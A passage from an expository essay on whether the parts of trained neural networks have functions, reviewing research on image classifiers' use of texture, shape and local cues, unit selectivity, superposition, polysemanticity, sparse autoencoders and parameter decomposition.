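so the class with the fewest disagreements has the highest score. On pictures of horses, the horse score averages 160, because 280 parts agree with the codeword and 120 disagree. On pictures of other things, it averages about 0.

The score is therefore tuned to horses, even though each of the 400 hidden parts responds to half of all classes. As in the three-neuron example, the tuned part is a direction in activation space. The claim that no part is tuned to any object holds for the individual hidden parts but not for the network as a whole. The commenter's second condition, that the components be neatly arranged, requires a readout that provides the tuning the individual components lack.

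In some of the batch-normalisation experiments, the output layer was also random and frozen, but it still became tuned to objects. A part is tuned if it responds to the right thing, whether or not its own weights have changed. Training adjusted the earlier layers until pictures of horses tended to produce activity along the random direction that the output layer already used for horses.

Every accurate classifier with such a readout has a direction like this, so finding Wentworth's horse vector just before the readout would tell us very little about how the network recognises horses. Finding a horse direction several layers earlier would tell us more.

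### Can a random part have a function?

A part that responds to 500 unrelated classes still helps separate them from the other 500. That is a causal-role function in Cummins's sense, though a small one. Silencing one of the 400 parts reduces $d$ by one for about half of all pairs of classes, which raises the bound on confusing those pairs by about 8%. Silencing a single part might not visibly change accuracy, but silencing many would.

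Whether the part also has a selected-effect function depends on how it came to respond as it does. The clearest case is a trained output in an error-correcting code. Training shaped the output for 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9 to separate those digits from the others, and it has its present weights because separating them lowered the loss. If it doesn't activate when the network is shown a 5, it is malfunctioning, even if its group of digits looks arbitrary.

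There is a weaker case for saying that a random hidden neuron with a trained readout has a function. Chance determined what the neuron responds to, as it largely does in the lazy regime, and training determined only how much its response counts towards the output. This is close to what Dretske called recruitment. If that is enough for a function, the neuron can have the function of separating certain classes, but it has none if a function must also explain why the neuron responds as it does.

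Training only the batch normalisation is closer to selecting among existing parts. Frankle and colleagues found that this training reduced the multipliers of roughly a quarter to a third of the random features almost to zero. Setting these multipliers to exactly zero left accuracy unchanged, so training had effectively removed those features. When they trained all the weights, only about 5% of multipliers were that small in most networks. Batch normalisation training therefore kept some random features and eliminated others, and those it kept probably survived at least partly because of their effect on the loss.

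However, a feature's survival doesn't show which of its effects kept it in the network. A feature may separate both horses from cows and submarines from teapots, but only one of these separations may have kept it there. The other may be a side effect, like the green colour of Sober's balls. A researcher could test this by retraining the network from the same random weights without any images of submarines or teapots. If the feature still survived, separating those two classes wasn't necessary for its survival.

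The commenter's component could have a function by these standards, but it would be a mistake to call it a horse detector that malfunctions when it responds to a tarantula leg. If training had kept the component partly because it separates tarantulas from other spiders, responding to the leg would be part of its function, and failing to respond would be the malfunction.

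## Do real image classifiers rely on unrelated partial cues?

Many weak cues can be enough for accurate recognition, but trained classifiers might still use better evidence. Researchers usually investigate this by cutting pictures into pieces, swapping their textures or hiding most of their pixels, and then checking what a network still recognises. These tests show what evidence the network as a whole uses, but they show much less about any single part, because a part that helps the network use a cue may also respond to other things.

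### Evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that can't use the overall arrangement of an object. Their BagNet processes small square patches of a photograph separately. For each patch it computes 2,048 features, and a weighted sum turns these into evidence for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The score for a class is the average over all $N$ patches:

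$$s_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{\text{class}}\cdot f(\text{patch}_n).$$

The score is an average over patches, so it doesn't depend on where the patches are. An image of five loose wheels would get a higher bicycle score than a photograph of a bicycle.

The photographs were 224 pixels wide. With patches 17 pixels wide, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of the photographs, which matched AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%.

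Because the patches' contributions add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches produced each answer. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. It identified bridegrooms mainly by where the suit meets the neck, and used typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer.

BagNets show that local evidence is enough for good results on ImageNet, but ordinary classifiers can use more. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge masked several patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by masking each patch separately adds up to the evidence lost by masking them all, as long as the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16, a standard classifier, for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and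 more accurate networks. When they scrambled photographs into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling method doesn't work for some other designs, including ResNets, so that result may not extend to them.

A BagNet could easily contain a feature that responds only to fingers, but it can't contain a detector for the outline of a whole tench, because no patch is large enough to show one.

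### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used an automatic repainting method to make pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and a standard ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

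The preference depended on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape in 81% of the counted answers. They also tested BagNets, to check that the repainting had really removed the local evidence:

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet, correct class in top five | Repainted ImageNet, correct class in top five |
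|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

(Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture.)

The same design can therefore learn to use either kind of evidence, depending partly on which lowers the loss. But this doesn't support the LessWrong commenter's picture of mixed components, because a network that classifies the cat as an elephant may contain a neuron precisely tuned to elephant skin. It may even contain a cat-shape detector with too little influence to change the answer.

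### Was it texture at all?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports three faults in the test with repainted pictures. The supposed textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

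Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of evidence at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A grid of nine squares keeps most local shapes intact, but a grid of 36 breaks up many of them. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while preserving edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

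| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions.)

They concluded that the basic ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape. But the comparison is somewhat biased against texture because, by their own measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the shape. Their follow-up tests, which removed two kinds of evidence at once, support the conclusion better. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

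This weakens the BagNet account less than the title suggests. A square in the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of 33-pixel patches would lie entirely inside one, and the shuffling would presumably hurt a BagNet badly too. With the coarser grid, about 43% of the patches stay intact, and the basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy. It seems to rely largely on small pieces of shape and texture whose position in the picture matters fairly little.

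Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a score for preferring shape over texture can hide how well a network uses either. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. On the repainted pictures, the networks they tested matched the shape about 20% of the time and the texture about 30%, even when they could choose only among the test's categories. The preference score leaves out the remaining answers, about half of the total, which matched neither.

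Kim and colleagues' replacement test presents shape and texture in separate pictures and scores how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its classes. The score is 1 divided by the rank, so a correct class in second place scores 1/2. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the older one. Training methods that improved accuracy also tended to improve the use of both cues. But Kim and colleagues chose classes with a recognisable shape or texture, so the test shows what a network can use when it gets one clean cue, not which cue decides the answer when both are present.

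### Do newer networks use the whole shape?

A direct test of whether networks use the arrangement of parts is to show them pictures that contain the same pieces in different places. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues generated sets of 16 square pieces that show, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025). A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

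BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The results for newer networks varied enormously, even when their ordinary accuracy was similar:

| Transformer | Correct on ImageNet | Both arrangements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the evidence a network uses. The best networks came close to human scores. Training on repainted pictures made networks prefer shape on the older test but barely helped on this one, so preferring shape is apparently not the same as using the arrangement of a whole object.

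Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. In transformers like this, attention passes information between patches of the image. The score fell sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer receive information only from patches one or two steps away, but changed little when they let it receive information only from more distant patches. This narrows the use of arrangement down to certain layers, but not to particular neurons.

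Other recent results support the same conclusion. In the table from Burgert and colleagues, CLIP's losses were very close to people's. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still favour texture on a small test with conflicting cues, and that using language to guide training moves them towards shape. Like the older test, this one combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, so the same objections may apply.

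Some systems take both a picture and a written question, and the wording can also affect which cues they use. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), instructions can push such a system towards shape or texture, but seldom reverse its usual bias completely.

Older image classifiers with basic training seem to rely mainly on local evidence, including local shape. Some newer ones, especially those trained with language or without labels, use the arrangement of whole objects far more. Burgert and colleagues also found that results varied by subject, with classifiers of satellite and aerial images depending heavily on texture and many classifiers of medical images depending heavily on colour. As of late 2026, the claim that image classifiers recognise texture rather than shape is therefore too simple.

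### Evidence that people can't see

An adversarial example is a picture that a network misclassifies because of a change too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many of these changes work by altering real evidence that, unlike texture and shape, people can't see.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to a picture, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still does after the most harmful small change $\delta$:

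$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A feature can easily be useful without being robust. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, each value averages 0.01 above its usual level in pictures of horses and 0.01 below it in other pictures, with independent random variation of 0.2. A single value provides almost no evidence, but the sum of all 3,072 deviations averages about 31 for horses and −31 for other pictures, with a spread of only 11, so its sign is right about 99.7% of the time. Yet lowering every value in a horse picture by 0.02 gives it a total typical of the other pictures. Real pixels don't vary independently, so the actual numbers would be less extreme.

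To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered every photograph in a training set until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. They always replaced each class with the same other class, so every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, every label was wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

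| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with randomly chosen labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always replaced by the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet is a version with fewer classes.)

The last row is the most convincing. A network that had learned only from visible features would call an ordinary dog a cat, so the correct answers in that row must come from something else. The result with random labels is less conclusive, because a little visible evidence can survive the alteration, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get a small amount of accuracy from it.

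Some adversarial examples don't contain evidence of this kind. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and training on them didn't produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. They reveal a weakness of that network but not the evidence it normally uses. The distinction between human and machine evidence isn't always sharp, either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images.

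A feature in this sense is a property of pictures, and a network may compute it with one neuron or with thousands. A neuron that responded only to one pattern that people can't see would be very well tuned, but its responses would probably look random to them.

### Confidence from fifty pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) examines how little of an image a network needs to classify it. The procedure hides pixels step by step, each time choosing those whose removal least reduces the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the last 5% of pixels, about 51 of 1,024, usually looked like meaningless specks.

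| Who classified the pictures | What they saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Whole picture | 95.2% |
| The same ResNet18 | 5% chosen for it | 94.8% |
| Another ResNet18 | 5% chosen for the first one | 25.8% |
| ResNet18 | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| People | 5% chosen for a network | 19.2% |

Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing relevant. On ImageNet, a standard network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to be 90% confident. Those pixels were often near the edge of the picture. For a pizza they showed mainly the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they showed sky.

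These results show that the chosen pixels are sufficient, but not that the network relies on them when given the whole picture. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the procedure searches for a choice that keeps one network confident. The failure of the second ResNet18 suggests that this choice is closely fitted to the first.

Carter and colleagues found that new networks trained on the chosen pixels reached about 95% accuracy, which they take as proof that the pixels contain genuine patterns. But the first network's answer guided the choice of pixels, so their positions alone may reveal that answer. Networks trained on random 5% subsets avoid this problem, and they still reached about 51%. A few dozen pixels therefore carry a surprising amount of real information, though much less than the 95% figure suggests.

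We also can't conclude anything definite about the network's parts from the specks. They might activate one neuron that normally responds to whole horses, or slightly activate hundreds of neurons that have nothing in common.

### Unrelated to each other, or to the object?

Some of this evidence comes from the object and some from its surroundings. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes it as exploiting superficial correlations that predict the answer in familiar data but fail when the data change. The fingers in tench photographs are another example. If a network misclassifies an empty hand as a tench, a neuron that responds to fingers is still doing what it did in training.

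"Unrelated cues" can mean cues that are unrelated to each other or cues that are unrelated to the object. A patch of brown hair, the curve of an ear and a hoof look nothing alike, but each is a property of a horse. Rulers and fingers aren't properties of a tumour or a fish, but they were closely correlated with those objects in the training pictures. If fingers had appeared equally often with every class, whatever else was in the picture, they could not have helped to lower the loss.

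The experiments provide plenty of evidence that classifiers combine unrelated cues, and good evidence that they sometimes use cues from outside the object. The commenter's component, which responds to horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, would be different because the mixture is inside a single part. A BagNet could have separate features for fingers, fins and wet grass, or it could have features that each respond to some mixture of the three, with readout weights that undo the mixing. Both versions would extract the same evidence from the same patches and give the same answers.

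## What do the parts of trained networks respond to?

Researchers have to look inside a classifier to find out whether it has separate parts for fingers, fins and wet grass, or parts that mix them. The best-known mixed part is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, they adjusted images to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. This neuron is very close to the kind of component the LessWrong commenter described.

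The same network also contains neurons with much more coherent responses. Some respond to curved edges at one particular angle. As the picture is rotated, they gradually stop responding and a neighbouring curve detector starts to respond. Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how these neurons detect curves, and when they set such weights by hand, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. So the neurons in InceptionV1 are neither all tuned nor all arbitrary mixtures.

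Some neurons only seem to respond to unrelated things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron in a language model may respond to several meanings because they share a word. For example, a neuron that seems to respond to both rivers and finance might just respond to the word "bank".

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for coherent responses more systematically. They studied VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and airfields. In networks of this type, the same neuron examines every position in the picture, and researchers call the whole set of its responses a unit. For each unit, Bau and colleagues marked the positions where its activation was in the top 1%, and compared them with the positions of 1,825 visual concepts:

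$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area where both the unit and the concept are present}}{\text{area where at least one of them is present}}.$$

The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected aeroplanes, although nobody had labelled any objects in the training pictures. On another set of photographs, it distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

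An overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a unit's marked area covers only 1% of all positions. If a concept covers 5% of positions, the overlap can't exceed 20%, even if the unit never responds to anything else. But a unit can reach 4% and still respond often to other things, so a unit with a label may still be polysemantic.

*Network Dissection* (2017), an earlier study using this approach, found that rotating the activation space destroys the match between units and concepts without making the network any worse at telling classes apart. Training therefore favors neurons over other directions in these networks, since otherwise the rotated axes should have matched concepts just as well.

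### What happens without the tuned units?

If recognition depends on units tuned to particular classes, silencing those units should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this using an index of class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{other}}}.$$

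Here $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0.

Researchers silenced units one at a time and measured how much the loss increased. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity barely predicted the increase, with a correlation of 0.095. In a CIFAR-10 classifier the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

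But a unit with low class selectivity may still respond to a single feature that several classes share. Suppose a fur detector responds equally to five classes out of ten and never to the others. Its selectivity is $(1-4/9)/(1+4/9)$, or about 0.38. A unit that responds equally to five unrelated classes gets the same score. Morcos and colleagues noted that they hadn't measured selectivity for features such as fur, so their results might not extend to it.

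Overall loss can also hide damage to a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit often does significant damage to a few classes, even when overall accuracy hardly changes. The results from Bau and colleagues for ski resorts show this very clearly:

| Units silenced, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
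|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. Silencing just the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. None of the four was tuned to ski resorts or to a bizarre mixture of things. A unit that detects snow can help the network recognise ski resorts, just as a valve helps the heart to pump.

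Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by how much damage their removal did to this class, so the table doesn't show that units do the jobs their labels suggest. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a related criticism of the whole approach, that a unit may match a concept without helping the network to use it. Removing units typically reduced accuracy on a class by only about 8%, though in one extreme case by 50%.

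Ablation also can't show whether training needed to produce a unit like the one silenced, because the network learned its weights with that unit in place. If several units do the same job, silencing one may have no visible effect even though the job is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training by adding a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded the average class selectivity of all the units before the output layer.

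Penalising selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowered its average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy on new pictures from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, it was still about as accurate as the network trained without the penalty. A CIFAR-10 network lost only about 2% accuracy when its selectivity was cut to about a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity reduced the ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and a large reward brought it down to about 25%.

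The penalty might only have shifted selectivity from single units to mixtures of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sum of units and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. We would expect this exception if an accurate classifier needs tuned directions near its readout.

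These experiments are good evidence that networks can recognise objects without units tuned to classes, but they don't show that such units lack functions in ordinary networks. Horses digest fat without a gall bladder, but the human gall bladder still has a function. On the selected-effect theory, whether these units have a function depends mainly on whether selectivity lowered the loss compared with the alternatives available during training. Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy on new pictures, but gradient descent uses only the training pictures. Selectivity could lower the loss on the training pictures while slightly reducing accuracy on new ones.

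### Mixing to save room

InceptionV1 offers a clue about why mixed neurons form. A neuron in one of its layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads information about cars over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and has no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this mixing "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs and then combined them again. They suggested that mixing saves neurons, and that a later layer can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

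Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this kind of sharing. Their model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

In the smallest case, two features share one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. If both are present at full strength, they cancel, and the model detects neither.

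Sharing $h$ is worthwhile if the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. If the model uses $h$ for the first feature alone, its best output for the second is always $p$, which gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. If the features share $h$, the squared error is 2 when both are present and 0 otherwise, or $2p^2$ on average. With $p = 0.1$, sharing reduces the error from 0.09 to 0.02. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one third.

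Elhage and colleagues also trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A regular pentagon shows how the activation function makes this possible. Five features have directions of length 1 that point to its corners, so neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 then produces a readout of 1 for itself and 0.31 for each neighbour. The other two readouts are negative, and the activation function sets them to 0. We can also remove the neighbours' false readouts by making the directions about 20% longer, which raises the positive readouts to 1.45 and 0.45, and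 then subtracting 0.45 from every readout. This leaves 1 for the active feature and 0 for its neighbours.

But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, both of their readouts fall to 0, and the absent feature between them gets a readout of 0.45. This false reading has no function and is a side effect of the arrangement. Training doesn't remove it because it rarely happens.

If superposition explains a neuron's mixed responses, then sharing neurons between features has a plausible selected-effect function, since it lets the layer store more features, which lowers the loss. Which features share a neuron may still be arbitrary. If the five features were equally important and equally rare, any order around the pentagon would work equally well. In real networks, it also matters which features appear together, so training may be more likely to combine cars with dogs than cars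 with roads. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of their results would carry over to real networks.

### Mixing by chance

Mixed neurons can also form when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues studied a model much like Elhage's but with at least as many neurons as features. Some neurons still responded to two features.

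The cause is random starting weights and a penalty on the total size of the activations. Each feature starts with small weights to all the neurons. Reducing the error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. If, at some point, the growth rate is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 gains 0.15 and loses 0.1, so it grows, but a weight of 0.15 gains 0.075 and loses 0.1, so it shrinks. The growth rate falls as the feature becomes better represented, so more weights shrink to zero until only one is left. That weight usually belongs to the neuron that happened to respond most strongly to the feature at the start.

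If dogs and aeroplanes both happen to start with their strongest weights on the same neuron, both may end up there. What happens next depends on the signs of the weights. If they are the same, the features interfere with each other and the larger weight drives out the smaller. If they are opposite, the neuron goes up for dogs and down for aeroplanes, and nothing in training separates them. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, each with a $1/m$ chance of sharing a strongest neuron and an even chance of having opposite signs there. So the expected number of mixed neurons is roughly

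$$\frac{n^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, this gives 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The experimental results fitted the formula well across that range. By the same formula, the expected number would fall below one only in a layer of more than 16,000 neurons.

A neuron that combines dogs with aeroplanes in this way may respond to each of them because doing so lowered the loss. But the combination itself has no function, because two separate neurons would have worked just as well. In this respect it is like the chin in Gould and Lewontin's example.

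This result assumes that no two features ever appear in the same input. If a picture contained both a dog and an aeroplane, their effects on the neuron would cancel, so separate neurons would give a lower loss. Training might then separate the features, or it might get stuck first. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides other evidence that mixing depends on where training starts. Giving the neurons a negative constant at the start made them much purer, with a loss comparable to that of the best models trained with an activation penalty.

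The two causes are hard to tell apart in a real network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, stresses that mixed responses alone don't show which cause produced them. To show that a layer uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, researchers would have to recover that many features from it. InceptionV1's car detector doesn't settle the question either, because the next layer also started with random weights, which could have put cars and dogs together there by chance.

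Neurons can also appear to respond to a mix of features because the features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that this can happen even when there are as many neurons as features. In that case, the neurons may be the wrong parts to examine.

### One picture, two sets of parts

We couldn't infer how a network's parts divide up the work even if we knew everything the network does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Recording one hidden neuron at every point likewise produces a complete picture of that neuron's responses, so we can't miss an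 unusual input that also activates it.

One of the skull networks came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The networks that generated the chosen pictures were copied with small changes, which could include added neurons and connections. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network to reproduce the skull picture.

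Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network's internal representations as fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that separate pieces of the network handle what could have been a single idea. A network might, for instance, draw the left and right halves of a face separately instead of using one symmetrical neuron for both. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing someone's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. The bred network had much less of both problems. Varying one of its weights was far more likely to change a single underlying concept.

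The two networks have the same output, so they score equally on any measure of final error. The selected-effect theory can still distinguish their parts, because the parts have different histories. In Picbreeder, a symmetrical neuron could persist because people liked the symmetrical pictures it produced, long before any of them looked like a skull. In the trained network, every change served to bring the colours closer to those of one fixed target. Both histories could give the parts functions, but probably different ones.

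The comparison changes several things at once, including whether there is a fixed goal and whether the network grows gradually, so we can't conclude that selection produces tidy parts and gradient descent produces messy ones. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed target would often produce fractured parts too. They offer only as a hypothesis that large models are fractured, since their experiments used networks that each draw one picture.

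### Are there better parts than neurons?

Perhaps neurons look mixed because they are the wrong units, and a better way of dividing up a network would reveal parts that each do one thing. A sparse autoencoder looks for such parts among the directions in activation space. It is a separate small network that researchers train to describe each activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

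$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{training loss} = \Big\|a-\sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The strengths $f_i$ can't be negative, and the last term pushes most of them to zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to divide a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into 4,096 features. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, for example, although no single neuron did so clearly.

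However, the dictionary has its own loss, which can favour parts that the original network doesn't have. Suppose a network stores fur and hooves as two perpendicular directions, and both are present with strength 1. Describing them with separate entries adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the last term of the loss. A single entry pointing halfway between them describes the same activity with strength $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only about 1.41. If fur and hooves appear together often enough, the autoencoder can reduce its loss by adding a "fur and hooves" entry.

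*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that such mixing depends on how often features appear together, not on whether they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs are uncorrelated but appear together in 81% of inputs. So a sparse autoencoder can itself produce polysemantic features, and using its features instead of neurons doesn't automatically remove the objection about neurons.

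A more serious doubt is whether these features belong to the network at all. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting points. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, found similarly interpretable features in trained language models and in models whose weights were still random. A feature that exists before training can't have a function that training gave it, so finding an interpretable direction is not enough to show that training selected it.

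Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. This suits the selected-effect theory better, because weights are what training keeps and changes. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing all of a network's weights as a sum of components that meet three conditions:

- the components add up to the original weights;
- the network needs only a few of them for any given input; and
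- each component is as simple as possible.

For example, the weights of Elhage's pentagon form a table with five columns, one for each feature. A natural decomposition has five components, each containing one column and zeros everywhere else. If only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's component, even though all five overlap in the same two dimensions. Braun and colleagues' method recovered components of this kind from small models.

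Their method needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. For each input, the newer method estimates how important every component is, then weakens the seemingly unimportant ones by random amounts. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong, and the method corrects it. This is a stricter test than silencing one part at a time, because backup parts are less likely to mask each other's contributions. But both papers tested the approach on small models where the researchers largely knew what to look for. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still treats finding an interpretable way to divide up ordinary models' weights as an unsolved problem.

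### Training networks to have simpler parts

Researchers can also train a network so that its parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. To find the circuit for a simple task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it good at that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

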